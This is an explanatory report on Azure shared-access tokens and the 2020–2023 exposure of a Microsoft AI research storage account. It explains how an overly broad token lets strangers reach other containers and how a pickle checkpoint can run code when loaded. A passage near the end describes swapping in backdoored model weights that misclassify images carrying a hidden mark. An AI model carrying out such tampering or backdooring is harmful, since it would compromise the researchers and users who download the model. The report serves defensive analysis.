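# Overly broad shared-access tokens and the exposure of AI research storage

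## How shared-access tokens work

A shared-access token is a string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to a set of stored files. Cloud storage companies offer these tokens so that owners can share files with people or programs without setting up an account for each one. The token is usually at the end of a web link, and anyone with the link can get the files by opening it or pasting it into a download script.

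AI researchers use such links because their files are often too large for a code-sharing site such as GitHub to handle comfortably. Training datasets can run to terabytes, and a single checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights, made during or after training) can run to many gigabytes. So a research group will often publish its code on GitHub and link to data and checkpoints in cloud storage. Microsoft (2023) disclosed that one of its employees had published a link that gave far too much access. The token feature had worked as designed, and Microsoft said that neither it nor the storage service had a vulnerability.

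### Roles and bearer tokens

The more usual way to grant access to a file is to assign a role. Suppose an engineer needs to read a file that her company keeps in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An administrator adds an entry to Azure's records that links her identity to a permission (reading) and to the part of the storage that holds the file. The administrator can also assign a role to a group or to a managed identity, which is an account that a cloud provider gives to a program so that it can sign in without a stored password. When the engineer signs in and requests the file, Azure checks her roles and either grants or refuses access. The administrator can list the role holders and remove one without affecting the others.

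A bearer token is a credential that works for anyone who has it, with no further proof of identity, like a train ticket with no name on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for sending such tokens over the web, defines them by possession.

Azure's version is the shared access signature (SAS), a signed string, usually part of a web link, that grants specified permissions on Azure storage until a set time. A SAS is a bearer token, and Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that the string contains all the information Azure needs to authorise a request, so Azure keeps no record of the holder.

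Microsoft's 2012 post *Introducing Table SAS (Shared Access Signature), Queue SAS and update to Blob* illustrates the intended use with a phone app that stores customers' address books in Azure. Without tokens, the company's own server has to relay every request between the phone and storage. With tokens, the server verifies the customer's identity and gives the app a token that covers that customer's entries for 30 minutes, so the app can access storage directly. The app requests a new token every 15 minutes, and the server stops renewing if the customer stops paying. The server issues these narrow, short-lived tokens automatically, whereas a researcher who makes a single token by hand and pastes it into a project's instructions is using the same mechanism for a rather different purpose.

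### Storage accounts and account keys

Azure's top-level unit of storage is the storage account. The owner divides it into containers, which hold the files that Azure calls blobs. A storage account can also host message queues, tables and shared network drives.

Azure generates two 512-bit account keys for each new storage account, according to Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys*. Either key gives full access to the account's data and can sign SAS tokens. Having two lets the owner switch programs to one key while replacing the other.

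An account key belongs to the storage account rather than to a person. Anyone whose role includes permission to list the keys can copy one, and Azure's standard Owner and Contributor roles include that permission. A researcher with the Contributor role on a storage account can therefore make a token for the whole account without asking for approval.

### Building a token

Take an invented storage account called "visionlab". It has three containers: "public-models", "training-images" and "staff-backups". A researcher wants outsiders to be able to download the public models, and decides to make an account SAS, the kind signed with the storage account's own key. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* sets out the fields, each with a short code. The researcher fills them in like this:

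| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Version (sv) | 2022-11-02 | Fixes which edition of Azure's rules applies to the token |
| Services (ss) | b | Covers blobs; q, t and f would add queues, tables and file shares |
| Resource types (srt) | sco | Allows operations on the service (such as listing the containers), on containers (listing the files in one) and on objects (opening a file) |
| Permissions (sp) | rl | Allows reading and listing; w would add writing, d deleting |
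| Expiry (se) | 2027-01-31T00:00:00Z | Ends the token's life at midnight, universal time, on that date |
| Protocol (spr) | https | Refuses unencrypted connections |

Three optional fields stay empty. A start time would delay when the token starts working, an IP range would limit it to certain network addresses, and an encryption scope would set how Azure encrypts files uploaded with the token.

The next step is to write the values in a fixed order, one per line, with the account's name at the top. Microsoft calls the result the string to sign. An empty field still takes a line. In the block below, the left column shows the string and the right column explains it.

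```
visionlab                 account name
rl                        permissions
b                         services
sco                       resource types
                          start time (empty)
2027-01-31T00:00:00Z      expiry
                          IP range (empty)
https                     protocol
2022-11-02                version
                          encryption scope (empty)
```

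Then comes the signature:

signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(account key, string to sign))

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a 256-bit code. A computer that has the key can calculate the code quickly. Without the key, no one has a practical way to produce the right code for a new text, even after collecting the codes of many other texts. Base64 only rewrites the 256 bits as 44 printable characters so that they fit in a link.

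The finished token, with a dummy in place of the signature, is:

```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rl&se=2027-01-31T00:00:00Z&spr=https&sig=DUMMYSIGNATURE
```

To make a working link, the researcher takes the web address of a file in "public-models", adds a question mark and appends the token.

The researcher has made a mistake that is easy to miss. The link points to one file in one container, but no field of the token specifies a container or a file. The services and resource types fields specify only broad categories, and the only name in the string to sign is the account's. A stranger can therefore cut the token off the end of the link and attach it to another address in the same account. The token lets the stranger list the containers, find "staff-backups", and then list and read everything inside it.

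How much harm a token can do depends on its scope (what it reaches), its permissions (what it allows there) and its lifetime (how long it works). For an account SAS, small edits before signing change all three. Adding w and d to the permissions lets the holder overwrite and delete files. Typing 2057 instead of 2027 in the expiry date adds thirty years, and the resulting token looks almost the same as one that expires in thirty minutes. Azure once limited blob tokens to one hour unless the owner could revoke them individually, but Microsoft dropped that limit in 2012.

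### What Azure checks when someone uses the link

When Azure receives a request with a token attached, it rebuilds the string to sign from the fields in the link, runs the same calculation with its own copy of the account key, and compares the result with the signature in the request. If the two match, someone with the key must have approved exactly these fields. A holder who changes "rl" to "rwdl" to try to delete files will fail, because the altered string needs a different signature, which the holder can't make without the key.

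Azure also checks the request against the token's fields. The request must arrive before the token expires, use the permitted protocol, come from a network address in the permitted range if the token sets one, and be for an operation the token allows. A request with an invalid token gets the error code 403, "Forbidden", according to Microsoft's *SAS tokens for your storage containers*.

Azure cannot distinguish the intended collaborator from a stranger who found the link in a search engine, because both send the same token. Restricting the token to an IP range limits its use to a particular network, which helps somewhat inside a company but doesn't help when the link is meant for the public.

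An account SAS does not identify who created it. Two colleagues who hold the same account key and enter the same values will produce identical tokens, so the signature proves only that the creator had the key.

### Why there is no record of issue

Azure plays almost no part in making these tokens. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the report by Wiz, the security company that found the Microsoft link, explains that when a user fills in the token form on Azure's website, the browser downloads the account key and signs the token on the user's own machine. The signing therefore creates no event or token object in Azure. *Delete and ReSAStore*, by the security company WithSecure, points out that a SAS is only an HMAC over a string in a set format, so anyone with the key can make one offline, without the website.

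A partial exception is a management call, documented in Microsoft's *Storage Accounts*, that takes the desired fields and returns a signed account SAS. Creating a token this way does require a request to Azure. Fetching the account key also requires a request, which Azure can refuse to people without the right role. But somebody who has fetched the key once can then sign any number of tokens without sending Azure another request.

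Azure keeps no list of shared-access tokens, so an administrator cannot look up which ones are in circulation. With the account key, the administrator can test a token they come across, but cannot recover the tokens other people have made. The storage account's settings can show it as private even when a link on a public web page gives access to everything in it. If the owner has turned on logging for the account, the logs record requests and the permissions of the tokens used to make them, but they do not show tokens that nobody has used yet. In its guidance on attacks against storage, Microsoft lists creating a long-lived SAS as a way for an intruder to keep access. Microsoft acknowledges there that storage accounts do not monitor these tokens, and that it is hard to tell whether valid ones exist until someone uses them.

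Suppose a token covers a named container for all of 2023, and the owner deletes the container in June. According to WithSecure, if the owner later creates a new container with the same name, the old token may open it, because the string to sign identifies the container only by name.

### Cancelling one token

Revoking a token means making it stop working before it expires. An administrator can revoke a role by deleting its entry, but an account SAS has no entry to delete. On Azure's side, the token depends only on the key.

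Say that three tokens have been signed with the first key of "visionlab". Token A is the link in the public repository. Token B lets a nightly training job read images, and token C lets a partner university upload its results. The owner discovers that A is too broad and cancels it by having Azure replace the first key. The next time someone presents A, Azure calculates a signature with the new key, finds that it differs from the one in the link, and refuses the request. It refuses B and C for the same reason, although nothing was wrong with either. Any program that had been using the old key directly also stops working. A token signed with the second key would still work.

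The owner then has to make and deliver new versions of B and C, which is simple if the owner remembers that they exist. Azure keeps no list of issued tokens, so the owner may not learn about B until the training job fails overnight. That risk is a reason to hesitate before changing a key, but when a token is already public, any delay prolongs the exposure.

In its 2023 account of its own leak, Microsoft says that an owner can revoke a SAS at any time by changing the parent key, and that finer revocation is possible at the container level. Changing the key does revoke the SAS, but Microsoft leaves out that it also revokes every other token signed with that key. Container-level revocation depends on stored access policies, which an account SAS does not support, according to Microsoft's reference page.

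### The three kinds of SAS

An account SAS is signed with the account key and can cover the whole storage account, including several services. A service SAS is also signed with the account key, but it covers only one service and can be limited to a single container or file. A user delegation SAS is signed with a short-lived key that Azure issues to a signed-in user or service.

The last of these, the user delegation SAS, restores some of what the account SAS gives up. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* lists the identity of whoever requested the signing key as a required field. The holder gets only the permissions that appear both on the token and in that person's roles, so a token that lists delete permission can't be used to delete if its maker could only read. The owner can cancel the token without changing the account key, either by revoking the delegation key or by removing the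 maker's role, though Azure warns of a delay. Revoking the delegation key still cancels every other token signed with it, so the problem of A, B and C remains on a smaller scale. Microsoft first offered this kind of token only for blobs, but it now also covers tables, file shares and queues, as ellievail (2026) announced in *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* on the company's storage blog.

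An ordinary user delegation SAS identifies the person who created it, but it is still a bearer token, so anyone who finds it can use it. In February 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) introduced a public preview of a variant that also identifies the recipient. This variant is not a bearer token because the recipient must sign in before it will work.

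### Tokens that a service records

Other credentials common in AI research are built differently. Hugging Face, a model hub, stores and distributes models and datasets. Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker, records training runs and often stores their data and checkpoints. People use both from scripts that run for hours with nobody there to type a password, so each service lets users create keys for their scripts.

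Such a key is a random string. Hugging Face's keys begin with "hf_", and the rest contains no permissions, expiry date or signature and has no meaning outside Hugging Face's systems. The service creates the key and records it in a database. When a script presents the key, the service looks it up, finds which user it belongs to and what it allows, and handles the request accordingly.

That difference removes most of the difficulties above. The user can open a settings page and see which keys exist. The service can warn the owner of a leaked key, because it has a record of who owns each key. If A, B and C were Hugging Face tokens, the user could delete A without affecting B or C.

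Anyone who finds a SAS can read its permissions and expiry date in the link. A Hugging Face or Weights & Biases key shows neither, and what it opens depends on its owner's access, which may include private models belonging to every organisation the owner has joined. Like a SAS, the key is a bearer token, so a stranger who copies it from a public file can use it as its owner would. If it has no expiry date, it works until somebody deletes it.

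## The Microsoft AI research leak, 2020 to 2023

The link that exposed Microsoft's storage account was part of an ordinary research release. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), a team from Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied image-recognition models that can withstand tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. Microsoft's blog post about the project, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, gives the example of a pig photograph that an ordinary model labels an airliner after a change too small for a person to see. The team trained many ordinary and many resistant models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted them to 12 other classification tasks. The resistant models were almost always the better starting point, so other researchers had a good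 reason to download them. The team offered every model to the public.

The researchers put the code in a GitHub repository called "robust-models-transfer", under Microsoft's name. The models stayed in an Azure storage account, and the repository's instructions included a link to download them. The storage account was private, so the link needed a token to work for outsiders, and the researchers used an account SAS.

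Readers outside Microsoft needed some token to download the models, so the company's statement that a researcher included the token "inadvertently" can't fully describe what happened. The researcher's mistake was to publish a token that gave access to much more than the models. Wiz found it in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage containers.

### Scope, permission and lifetime

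The token was too generous in scope, permission and lifetime, and each of these did a different kind of damage.

To publish the models, the team needed only a link to the model files, or at most to the container that held them. The token gave access to the whole storage account, where Wiz found 38 terabytes of private data in addition to the models. With an account SAS, the researchers could have kept the private data out of reach only by storing it in a different account.

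Neither company has explained how private data ended up in the same storage account as models meant for the public. The account's name, "robustnessws4285631339", is a weak clue. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training models, gives each project a workspace, and "ws" may stand for "workspace". According to Microsoft's *az ml datastore*, creating a workspace automatically creates a storage account, which then collects the project's logs and outputs. Packt's *Exploring the deployed Azure resources* shows that the service names another automatically created resource, a vault for passwords and keys, after the workspace, with a random number on the end. If "robustnessws4285631339" was created and named the same way, the team was publishing from the account where its everyday work was saved by default. This is a guess based on the name, and it would not explain why anyone put workstation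 backups there.

Downloading a model requires only read permission. The token gave full control, so a stranger could also overwrite or delete files, including the models that the repository told people to download. A full-control token limited to the models' container would have kept the backups private, but strangers could still have changed the models. A read-only token for the whole account would have prevented that tampering but exposed every backup.

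The token was set to expire on 6 October 2051. Its thirty-year lifetime far exceeded the one hour or less that Microsoft recommends for every SAS link. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* gives 9,999 years as the longest lifetime Azure allows for a token signed with an account key.

The comparison with the one-hour recommendation is a little unfair to the researchers, though. Microsoft published that recommendation after the leak, along with advice that programs should request a new link whenever they need one, which a page of instructions on GitHub can't do. If the team had pasted in a one-hour token, the download would have stopped working before most readers saw it. *Microsoft AI involuntarily exposed a secret giving access to 38TB*, by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, similarly argues that the link's long life is unsurprising because the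 researchers intended it to be public, and that the misconfiguration was in what it gave access to.

A read-only link to the models alone could have worked until 2051 without exposing anything that the team wasn't already giving away. But an expiry date limits the harm from mistakes that nobody has noticed. The researchers had made two, and the 2051 date meant that both would last until somebody found them.

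### Three years on GitHub

Wiz published a timeline of the case. The last column below adds a count of days from the token's first appearance.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The token first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 | 0 |
| 5 October 2021 | The token expires | 442 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date on GitHub changes to 6 October 2051 | 443 |
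| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft | 1,067 |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the token | 1,069 |
| 7 July 2023 | A replacement for the token appears on GitHub | 1,082 |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft completes its investigation of the possible impact | 1,122 |
| 18 September 2023 | Wiz and Microsoft disclose the leak | 1,155 |

Microsoft's account confirms the dates of the report and the invalidation, and Microsoft's *Month Archives* (2023) lists the company's post under 18 September. Only Wiz gives the dates from 2020 and 2021, which it could easily have established from the public repository's dated history of changes.

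In October 2021, someone with access to the account key must have made a new token and pasted it over the old one. Wiz describes this change as an update to the token's expiry, but nobody can extend a token once it is signed. The token was probably replaced because it had expired the day before, which would have made the download fail.

The first token expired after 14 months, which cut off access as intended and made someone revisit it. Its replacement gave full control of the whole account and was valid for exactly thirty years. Neither company says who created it or why that person chose 2051. Perhaps the aim was to avoid another broken link.

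The period from the link's first appearance to its invalidation lasted 1,069 days, or about two years and eleven months. The link probably stopped working briefly before it was renewed. Wiz gives dates without times, so that gap could have lasted anywhere from a few minutes to nearly two days.

The figure also depends on the first token having been as broad as its replacement. Wiz's report describes the scope and permissions of only the token that worked in 2023, which accounts for 626 of the days. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* that the over-permissive token had been publicly accessible on GitHub for three years. This gives the longer count some support, because it implies that the 2020 token had the same fault. Nobody has said when the backups arrived in the account, so strangers may have been able to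 read them for less time than the link worked.

Several news reports give different dates. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) says the token first reached GitHub on 5 October 2021, but that is the day the first token expired. CPO Magazine also counts from October 2021. This mistake shortens the exposure by more than 14 months. Computer Weekly's *38TB Microsoft data leak highlights risks of oversharing* (2023) says the link was shared in June 2023, the month Wiz found it, which would reduce a three-year leak to a few weeks at most. Morris (2023), in *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally leak 38TB of company data*, writes that Microsoft revoked the token one day after Wiz reported it, but both Microsoft and Wiz say it took two days.

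Microsoft responded quickly to the report. It says it revoked the token and blocked all outside access to the storage account. Blocking access would also have stopped legitimate downloads, and the link in the repository was dead for 13 days. On 7 July, the day a replacement for the token appeared, the paper's lead author, Hadi Salman, uploaded the project's models to Hugging Face, according to the change history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). One entry from that day adds 69 files. The team probably moved its public downloads to Hugging Face, although neither Wiz nor Microsoft says what replaced the token.

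### What the account held

Wiz reports that the 38 terabytes included backups of two employees' workstations. Its researchers found that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Microsoft describes the same material as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles, along with the two employees' Teams messages with colleagues.

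Microsoft counted the two people whose workstations had been backed up, while Wiz counted the 359 people whose messages were in the backups. A person's chat history includes what other people wrote to them, so two workstations used for a few years could easily hold messages from several hundred colleagues. The 30,000 messages average about 84 per person. Wiz's "employees" and Microsoft's "former employees" are also consistent, since the two workstation users may have left the company after making the backups.

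In its conclusion, however, Microsoft says that the exposed information was "unique to two former Microsoft employees" and their workstations. This is narrower than its summary a few paragraphs earlier, which also mentions their colleagues. A colleague who had written to either employee in confidence also had private messages exposed, even if they had never used or heard of the storage account.

Wiz says that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that the leak put no other internal services at risk. Both could be true if the passwords no longer worked, for example because Microsoft had closed the two people's accounts when they left. But Microsoft's post does not mention the passwords, Microsoft has not explained the discrepancy, and Wiz does not say that it tried them. Microsoft is in the best position to know whether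 other services were at risk, but outsiders cannot check its statement.

Some press reports were unclear about who had said what. The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* opens by reporting that Microsoft had confirmed the exposure of private keys, passwords and messages from hundreds of employees. The Microsoft statements it quotes confirm that backups and messages were exposed, but they do not confirm the keys, the passwords or the number of employees. CyberScoop's *Microsoft AI researchers exposed sensitive signing keys, internal messages* refers to signing keys in its headline, whereas Wiz had written of private and secret keys. Signing keys were a sensitive subject that month because Microsoft had recently explained how hackers based in China stole one from its systems. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz connects that theft with the storage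 account.

Sources differ on what the 38 terabytes contained. Redmondmag describes all of it as backup data from the two employees, and Morris calls the whole amount personal data. Wiz says only that the backups were among the 38 terabytes. Nobody has published a breakdown, but Trend Micro describes the contents as employee backups and AI research material, and research files probably took up a good part of the space in a research group's storage account. The volume hardly matters to the people affected, because a password file takes up only a few kilobytes. The 30,000 messages are a better guide to the harm.

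### Whether anyone else used the link

Wiz does not say in its report whether anyone else had accessed the account. Microsoft said in its post that it found no risk to customers, which is a separate question. When TechTarget asked Microsoft whether anyone besides Wiz had taken data, a spokesperson replied, "Our investigation did not identify any other unintended access."

How reassuring that is depends on what records Microsoft had. Microsoft has not said whether the researchers had turned on logging for the account. If they had, the investigators could have set aside the downloads of public models and looked for anyone who had opened a backup. According to Trend Micro, the logs record the file requested, the network address the request came from, how much data went out, and a code that distinguishes one token's requests from another's.

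Without logging, investigators would have had very little evidence. According to Wiz, Azure keeps summary figures on each account's traffic by default, but for no more than 93 days. Counting back from the day Wiz reported the leak, those figures would start in late March 2023 and cover less than a tenth of the time the link had been public, so they would not show whether a stranger had copied the backups in 2021. The figures are also totals, not records of individual requests.

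Tamari told TechTarget that an intruder would have needed no deep technical expertise and that "practically anyone" could have found and used the link. He was speaking for the company that made the discovery, but the facts support him. The link was in the instructions of a public repository under Microsoft's name, and it visibly contained the letters that granted permission to write and delete. But an intruder still had to think of looking, and most people who followed the instructions wanted a model, which the link gave them.

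Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, said in Deccan Herald's *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally exposed big cache of data* that the incident "could have been worse". No public evidence shows that anyone misused the token, or that anyone apart from Wiz even noticed it. Microsoft's answer fits equally well whether its investigation found nothing in three years of complete logs or had only three months of totals to examine.

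### The finding marked as a false positive

Microsoft already had a system for catching such mistakes by secret scanning, which automatically searches code and files for credentials, and it detected this one. Microsoft describes two scans that could have applied to the repository, which failed in different ways.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs one of these scans on changes to public code, and Microsoft supplies the part that looks for SAS links. At the time, it flagged links that pointed to sensitive content, such as private cryptographic keys or the disk images of virtual machines. The link in "robust-models-transfer" pointed to image-recognition models. A scan of this kind checks the file a link points to, but the danger here came from everything else the same token would open. Microsoft does not say how the scan treated this link, but its description suggests the scan would not have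 flagged it.

Microsoft runs the other scan itself, over the complete history of every public repository owned by the company or its affiliates. This scan did detect the link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft says it has since fixed the root cause, without saying what the cause was, when the scan detected the link, or whether a person or a program dismissed the finding.

A person could plausibly have made the mistake. Credentials in public code are normally there by accident, but a reviewer who looked up this finding would have seen a download link that researchers had published on purpose, in a repository created to give models away. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to read the token's fields or try the token on another address in the account. This account is conjecture, but the same difficulty affects any scanner that checks shared-access links, because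 some of them belong in public and the harmful ones look much the same.

After the leak, Microsoft expanded the detection it supplies to GitHub to cover any SAS token whose permissions or expiry date may be too generous. It also said that its own scan was now detecting and properly reporting all over-provisioned tokens.

Outside researchers found a token that casts doubt on this. On 28 September 2023, ten days after the announcement, Microsoft received a report of another broad SAS token in a public GitHub repository under its name, according to *ZDI-23-1527* (2023), an advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers. Trend Micro, whose researchers found the token, reports that it was in the installation instructions for PC Manager, a Microsoft program for tidying up Windows computers. The token allowed reading, writing, deleting and listing across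 a whole container, and it was valid until 16 March 2024. Earlier versions of the instructions had contained over-permissive tokens since November 2022.

The installer's file name includes the date 18 September 2023, and the token was set to expire exactly 180 days later. Microsoft's staff therefore seem to have created the token on the same day the company announced that its scan was catching all such tokens.

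The PC Manager token stayed public until an outsider reported it. The announcement can still be defended, since the scan may have flagged the token without anyone having dealt with it yet, or Microsoft may not have counted a token for a single container as over-provisioned. The same researchers found a second PC Manager token behind the download button on a Microsoft website, where a scan of code repositories could not be expected to find it.

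### Whether the SAS feature was at fault

Microsoft and Wiz agree on nearly all the facts but draw different lessons. Microsoft maintains that the SAS feature had no vulnerability. It says that people must create and handle SAS tokens properly, like any other secret, and that tokens handled this way can make a storage application more secure. Wiz says the root cause of the leak was the use of an account SAS token. It concludes that using these tokens for external sharing is "unsafe and should be avoided", and that owners should guard them as carefully as the account key.

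Microsoft is right that this was not a vulnerability in the usual technical sense. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what the design forbids, and here Azure allowed exactly the access that the signed token granted. Wiz doesn't claim otherwise, but it criticizes the design for making a serious mistake easy to commit, very hard to notice and awkward to undo.

Microsoft and Wiz are partly talking about different things, although Redmondmag presents Microsoft's remarks on revocation as a disagreement with Wiz. Wiz's verdict covers only the account SAS, and for outside sharing Wiz recommends the other two kinds, with certain settings. Microsoft defends "SAS tokens" in general and doesn't mention that there are different kinds. The first restriction its post lists is limiting access to a specific container, directory or file. An account SAS, the kind Microsoft's researchers had published,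 has no such setting, but a reader of the post could believe that the researchers had simply left it unused.

The history of the leak supports Wiz on this point. The people who made these tokens worked for Microsoft, which designed the feature. They, or colleagues on the same project, signed at least two over the life of the link, and Microsoft then dismissed the finding in its own check. If "handle it properly" was not enough to protect Microsoft's research group, it is doubtful advice for a university laboratory with no security staff. Microsoft partly concedes this. It says the feature has no vulnerability, but it also promises to keep hardening SAS tokens and to build more of its recommended practices into the default settings of storage accounts.

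Microsoft's position still has some merit. Any system that lets people share files by link will let them share too much, and banning one kind of token would not stop a hurried researcher from granting full control with another. The PC Manager tokens, for example, were service SAS tokens, each limited to one container, but they still let strangers overwrite the files inside.

Both Wiz and Microsoft had a commercial interest in how the leak was understood. Wiz sells cloud security, and its report includes a section on how customers can use its products to find SAS tokens and an invitation to book a demonstration. Wiz also recommends that organisations enforce their settings with a category of monitoring software that it offers. Microsoft sells Azure storage, so it had an incentive to call the leak one employee's error. Wiz's interest is a reason to be wary of its broader claims, such as its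 suggestion that AI work is creating a new kind of risk, for which a single leak is thin evidence. That interest matters less for the dates and contents of the leak, which are specific and which Microsoft did not dispute, or for the criticisms of the account SAS, most of which anyone can confirm in Microsoft's own documentation.

Much of what the public knows about the case comes from Wiz opening the account and examining its contents. Microsoft's post does not mention the 38 terabytes, the token's full-control permissions, the 359 employees or the 2051 expiry date. Trend Micro reports that Microsoft has since updated the rules of its reward programme for researchers who report security problems in Azure. The rules forbid using a token to reach someone else's data, and Microsoft asks anyone who finds a suspicious SAS token to report it without testing it and leave the investigation to the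 company. This protects the people whose files are in the account, but it also means that a researcher who found a similar link today could report that it looked too broad, while only Microsoft could say what it exposed.

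## What write permission added to the Microsoft leak

The exposed backups mainly endangered Microsoft and its staff. The token also gave permission to overwrite files, which put researchers outside Microsoft who were downloading the models at risk.

With a read-only token, the people harmed are the owner of the files and the people the files are about, and cancelling the token stops further copying. If the token also allows writing, somebody can replace a file that other people are about to download and open. Those people may never have heard of the storage account, and cancelling the token doesn't help anyone who already has the altered file.

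The harm from overwriting a file depends on what people do with it. Overwriting an old workstation backup would probably have harmed nobody outside Microsoft. But readers who followed the repository's instructions would download a model file and, as Wiz points out, feed it into a script.

### How loading a checkpoint can run code

A checkpoint consists mostly of numbers, often tens of millions of them. Opening a checkpoint can be dangerous because many Python programs save those numbers with pickle, Python's built-in method for turning an object in memory into a file and later turning the file back into an object.

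Programmers can define their own types of object, so a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the program saved. The loading program carries them out in order. One kind of instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. An ordinary checkpoint uses these instructions for tasks such as creating a grid of numbers of the right shape. But Python's standard loader will look up almost any function on the machine, including functions that start other programs. Whoever writes the file can therefore choose what the machine does while loading it, before the user has run the model.

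This is how pickle is meant to work. The format's official documentation, *pickle* (Kerr and Warsaw), warns readers never to load pickled data that somebody could have tampered with. The documentation contrasts pickle with JSON, a plain-text format that does not create this danger by itself.

For years, machine-learning software did little to guard against malicious pickle files. In March 2021, eight months after the Microsoft token first appeared on GitHub, the security company Trail of Bits inspected machine-learning libraries and reported that none of them limited the functions a pickle file could call (*Never a dill moment*, 2021). Python lets programs set such limits, but the company added that people can almost always get around them.

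### TensorFlow or PyTorch

Wiz says the exposed model files use pickle and are checkpoints in a format produced by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The TensorFlow claim is almost certainly wrong, because the research team built its ImageNet models on standard designs from Torchvision, the image library for PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival.

The team's other software supports the same conclusion. MadryLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a library called "robustness", which requires PyTorch. Salman and Ilyas, the paper's first two authors, helped write the library, and the group lists the paper's code among the projects that use it. MadryLab's *robustness.train module* describes loading checkpoints with the command "ch.load", and the examples in MadryLab's *robustness package* show that "ch" is the library's abbreviation for PyTorch.

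Wiz may have mistaken the files for TensorFlow checkpoints because their names end in ".ckpt", an ending TensorFlow users often give checkpoints. The ending is weak evidence, because PyTorch users can name a file however they like. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes even the usual endings, ".pt" and ".pth", as a convention. The repository's own code would settle the question, but it may no longer be public. In *Link to code is broken*, a post on the models' Hugging Face page, BenjoCowley reports that the link to GitHub has stopped working.

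The correction strengthens Wiz's warning, because PyTorch saves with pickle by default. If the files had been TensorFlow checkpoints, Wiz's argument about pickle would have been doubtful, since Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* recommends loading models from TensorFlow files as one way to avoid pickle.

### From Microsoft's page to the user's machine

A doctoral student who wanted one of these models in 2022 could read on Microsoft's research blog that all of them were available through the project's release page on GitHub. The page was under Microsoft's name, and only people with Microsoft's permission could edit it. Its download link led to Azure, and the encrypted connection confirmed that the file came from there. If she then ran a script to load the file, any code in it would have run with her own access to her files, her passwords and perhaps her university's computing cluster.

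The student had good reasons to trust every step, but those reasons all concerned where the file came from. Somebody with the token could have replaced the file without changing the blog, the GitHub page or the link, so even someone who checked the repository's history every day would not have noticed. *CWE-502*, a guide for Python programmers from the industry group Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), advises them to check data for tampering in transit even when a trusted source created it.

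Wiz concludes that an attacker could have put malicious code into all the models in the account and infected every user who trusted the repository. The conclusion is sound, though "every user" slightly overstates it, since anyone who had downloaded a model before the attacker altered it would have had a clean copy.

No source reports that anyone altered a file. Wiz writes only of what an attacker "could have" done. Microsoft's post discusses the exposed data but does not say whether the company checked the models for changes. Microsoft probably could have checked them, even if nobody had turned on logging. Copying a file leaves no mark on it, but changing one updates the modification date that Azure records, so a 2022 date on a model from 2020 would have been a reason to investigate. Outsiders who kept an early download could also have compared it with a later one.

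### Safer formats and loading defaults

Hugging Face developed a file format called safetensors to avoid the problem. A safetensors file contains the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, but no instructions for the loading program to carry out. When people still upload models as pickle files, Hugging Face lists the functions each file would import, so users can look for anything odd before loading it.

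PyTorch kept pickle but restricted its loader. In "weights-only" mode, according to PyTorch, the loader runs only the functions needed to rebuild a model's numbers and some other basic types of data, and cannot import anything else while loading. This mode became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, about a year and a half after Microsoft cancelled its token. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers' notice of the switch, calls the old default "inherently unsafe" and cites a case in which an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, attacked large computing clusters.

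PyTorch's new default does not apply when a program specifies a particular version of pickle. MadryLab used Dill, an extension of pickle, to save the checkpoints it published with its own library. If the code in "robust-models-transfer" also specified Dill when loading its files, updating PyTorch would not have protected the people who ran it.

Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular library of image models that let a malicious checkpoint run code. The developers fixed it in version 1.0.26. Scanning helps but has limits. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs identified two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's scanner works from a list of dangerous functions, and ReversingLabs researcher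 Zanki argued that such a list cannot keep up with new threats.

Even a perfect loader would not stop an attacker from changing a model's weights. The attacker could train a model to misclassify any picture that contains a certain small mark, save it as a valid safetensors file and replace the original with it. The loader would accept the file because nothing in it would run.

Testing a model's accuracy would catch only a crude swap. One of the team's models, a version of the small network ResNet-18 trained to resist fairly large changes to a picture, has a published accuracy of 53.12% on ImageNet. A user who repeated that test would notice a badly damaged copy, but a model that failed only on marked pictures would score about the same as the original. The team published these models for others to adapt to new tasks, so a hidden fault could have passed into models built on them, although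 further training might have weakened it.

### The PC Manager tokens

The two PC Manager tokens each covered a container that held the program's installers. People download installers to run them, so an attacker who could replace one wouldn't need pickle to get malicious code to run. Trend Micro describes how someone could have used each token to distribute a malicious program, and says its staff altered nothing belonging to Microsoft.

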